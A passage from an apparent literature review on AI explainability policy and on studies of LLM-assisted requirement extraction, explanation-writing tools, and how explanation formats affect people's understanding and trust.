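In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared EU, US and UK strategies, reports, laws and technical standards from 2018 onwards with research on explainability, and came to a pessimistic conclusion about the policies.

They found that most documents praise explainability without specifying who should receive an explanation, what it is for or what form it should take. Terms such as "end-users" could mean either the staff who operate a system or the people it is used to judge. The documents mostly leave these choices to the company supplying the system, which may have little time or incentive to do more than the easiest thing that looks compliant. Research offers limited help because researchers have concentrated on technical methods and have not agreed on what makes an explanation good.

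Nannini and colleagues called the ICO and Turing guidance the first comprehensive technical report on the subject from any government, but noted that it had not led to standards organisations could act on. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published careful research on how people understand explanations. NIST's 2023 framework for managing AI risks refers to that research but uses little of it, and sets no specific requirements for particular users or settings.

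Both the review and the experiments show a weakness in the *Blueprint*. Nannini and colleagues cited its call for explanations that are "clear, timely, understandable, and accessible" among the better American texts, but students who received almost the same words as an instruction mostly wrote pages that met none of those criteria for a patient. The review recommends precise definitions and requirements specific enough to enforce. In the experiments, however, more precise wording led a few more students to include particular facts, and enforcement led many more to do so, but neither produced clear writing. Vague wording is therefore only part of the problem, because people who build a system are also often bad at imagining the perspective of someone who did not.

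Nannini and colleagues studied policy texts and did not observe any organisation trying to follow one. Many of the texts were unfinished, including the AI Act, which did not yet contain a right to an explanation. Their account of American policy omits the credit notice rule, which is specific enough that most of their criticisms do not apply to it.

### Help with translating and writing

If developers struggle to turn a policy into a page that patients can read, helping them interpret the policy or write the page might do more than improving the policy. Researchers have tried both kinds of help with working professionals, but only in small studies.

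In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to search the GDPR and the AI Act clause by clause for clauses that require software to do something, and to write each as a requirement for engineers with a plain explanation. In a test with 25 software practitioners, the explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding from 3.29 to 4.17. All of them would use the tool as a starting point.

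On a scale of 1 to 5, expert evaluators gave the explanations 4.92 for clarity on the GDPR and 4.94 on the AI Act, but gave the requirements only 3.74 and 3.54 for correctness. A developer could therefore clearly understand a requirement that is partly wrong. The tool might help a team notice that an article applies to it, which British employers often failed to do, but a lawyer would still have to check the result.

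In *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) asked users which qualities they valued in explanations of software. They built the answers into a tool that drafts an explanation, checks it against the list and suggests changes, while the developer remains responsible for the content. Six practitioners wrote explanations with and without the tool, and 17 users compared them in pairs. The users were significantly more satisfied with the versions written with the tool. It also cut the average writing time by 24.4%, although with six writers that could be chance.

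These were replies to ordinary software complaints, not explanations of AI decisions, and nobody tested what readers understood. This matters because fluent text can be wrong. Obaidi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-written answers to programming questions were often incorrect, but people sometimes preferred them because they read well. A developer in 2026 can get prose at an eighth-grade reading level from a chatbot in seconds, so reading level may soon be the easiest requirement to meet. The developer would still have to tell the chatbot that the device is less accurate for some patients.

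### What recipients gain

Most tests of explanations ask people whether they feel that they understand. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, users preferred explanations in sentences to highlighted words on all six measures of quality, including satisfaction and understandability. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding text from a language model to charts of a model's reasoning raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. These results suggest that the students' unexplained pictures were a poor choice, but they don't show that people who read the text could have spotted a mistake or predicted what the system would do next.

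*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews studies in which explanations increased people's trust in a system even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations reduced it. Wrong explanations also made people, especially non-experts, classify things less accurately. In one study, people who had worked with incorrect written explanations of architectural styles later did worse without the AI as well. A policy judged by whether customers say they are satisfied could therefore reward a company for explanations that mislead them.

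*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received no explanation, a list of how much each factor mattered, a counterfactual with one alternative value, or a counterfactual with a range. To illustrate with invented figures, a refused borrower given a single value would be told "the lender would have accepted you with debts of £4,000", and one given a range would be told "the lender would have accepted you with debts of anything up to £4,300". Only the range significantly improved understanding and trust.

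If that result holds, it weakens the case for lists of factors, which American lenders must send and most post-hoc tools produce. It gives some support to the counterfactual explanations that the CJEU suggested. However, it comes from a single experiment with people who had no stake in the answer, and the other formats may have had benefits too small to detect. The researchers want tests in real applications.

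In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American volunteers labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each person chose between two labels 16 times and rated four labels one at a time. High accuracy, approval by a regulator, checking by their own clinician, and information about what the device added to usual care each made people more likely to trust the device, by 14.1% to 19.3%. Information about data privacy and how the company managed safety mattered less.

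The detailed policy in the student experiments did not mention regulatory approval or added value, so a student could have followed every line and still left out half of what these patients weighed most. Its drafters included sociologists and had spent months on the subject. A general list written by people with less time would probably fit patients worse, which is a reason to ask patients before writing one. But patients' preferences are an incomplete guide, because Zhu and colleagues measured trust and acceptance. Few people may choose a device because its label says it uses their age, yet a patient whose record contains the wrong age needs that line to catch the error.

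*Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* found that people trusted clinicians less when AI supported the clinicians' predictions, and preferred simple risk calculators with results that are easy to explain. However, they said they were equally likely to follow the advice whether or not AI was involved, so more trust may not change what patients do.
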